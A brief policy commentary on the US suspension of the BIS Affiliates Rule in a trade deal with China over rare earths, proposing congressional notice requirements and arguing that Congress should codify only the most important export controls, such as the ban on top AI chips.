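The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, which BIS had justified as necessary for national security, in exchange for China suspending its rare earth controls. If BIS was right, the suspension has harmed national security for more than a year, particularly because the End-User Review Committee added nobody to the Entity List for most of that time. Otherwise, exporters should never have had to comply with the rule.

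The President's best defence is that American factories needed rare earths. Pausing a rule is an easy concession for Washington to make when China cuts off supplies, and Congress would remove that option by writing the rule into law. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that the MATCH Act's limits on chipmaking equipment are likely to be "a pretty big red line" for Beijing. Congress should therefore risk retaliation only for the few controls that matter most, such as the ban on the best AI chips.

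Only the President can keep other controls out of a trade deal, and he has little reason to rule out trading them. Congress could still require the National Security Adviser to tell the responsible committees in writing, before any suspension, what the country would lose by it.

BIS should also have to give 60 days' notice before a suspended rule returns. For a rule to return on 10 January 2027, BIS would have had to give notice by 11 November 2026, two days after it published the latest extension. A notice requirement would push both governments towards suspensions long enough for companies to plan around.
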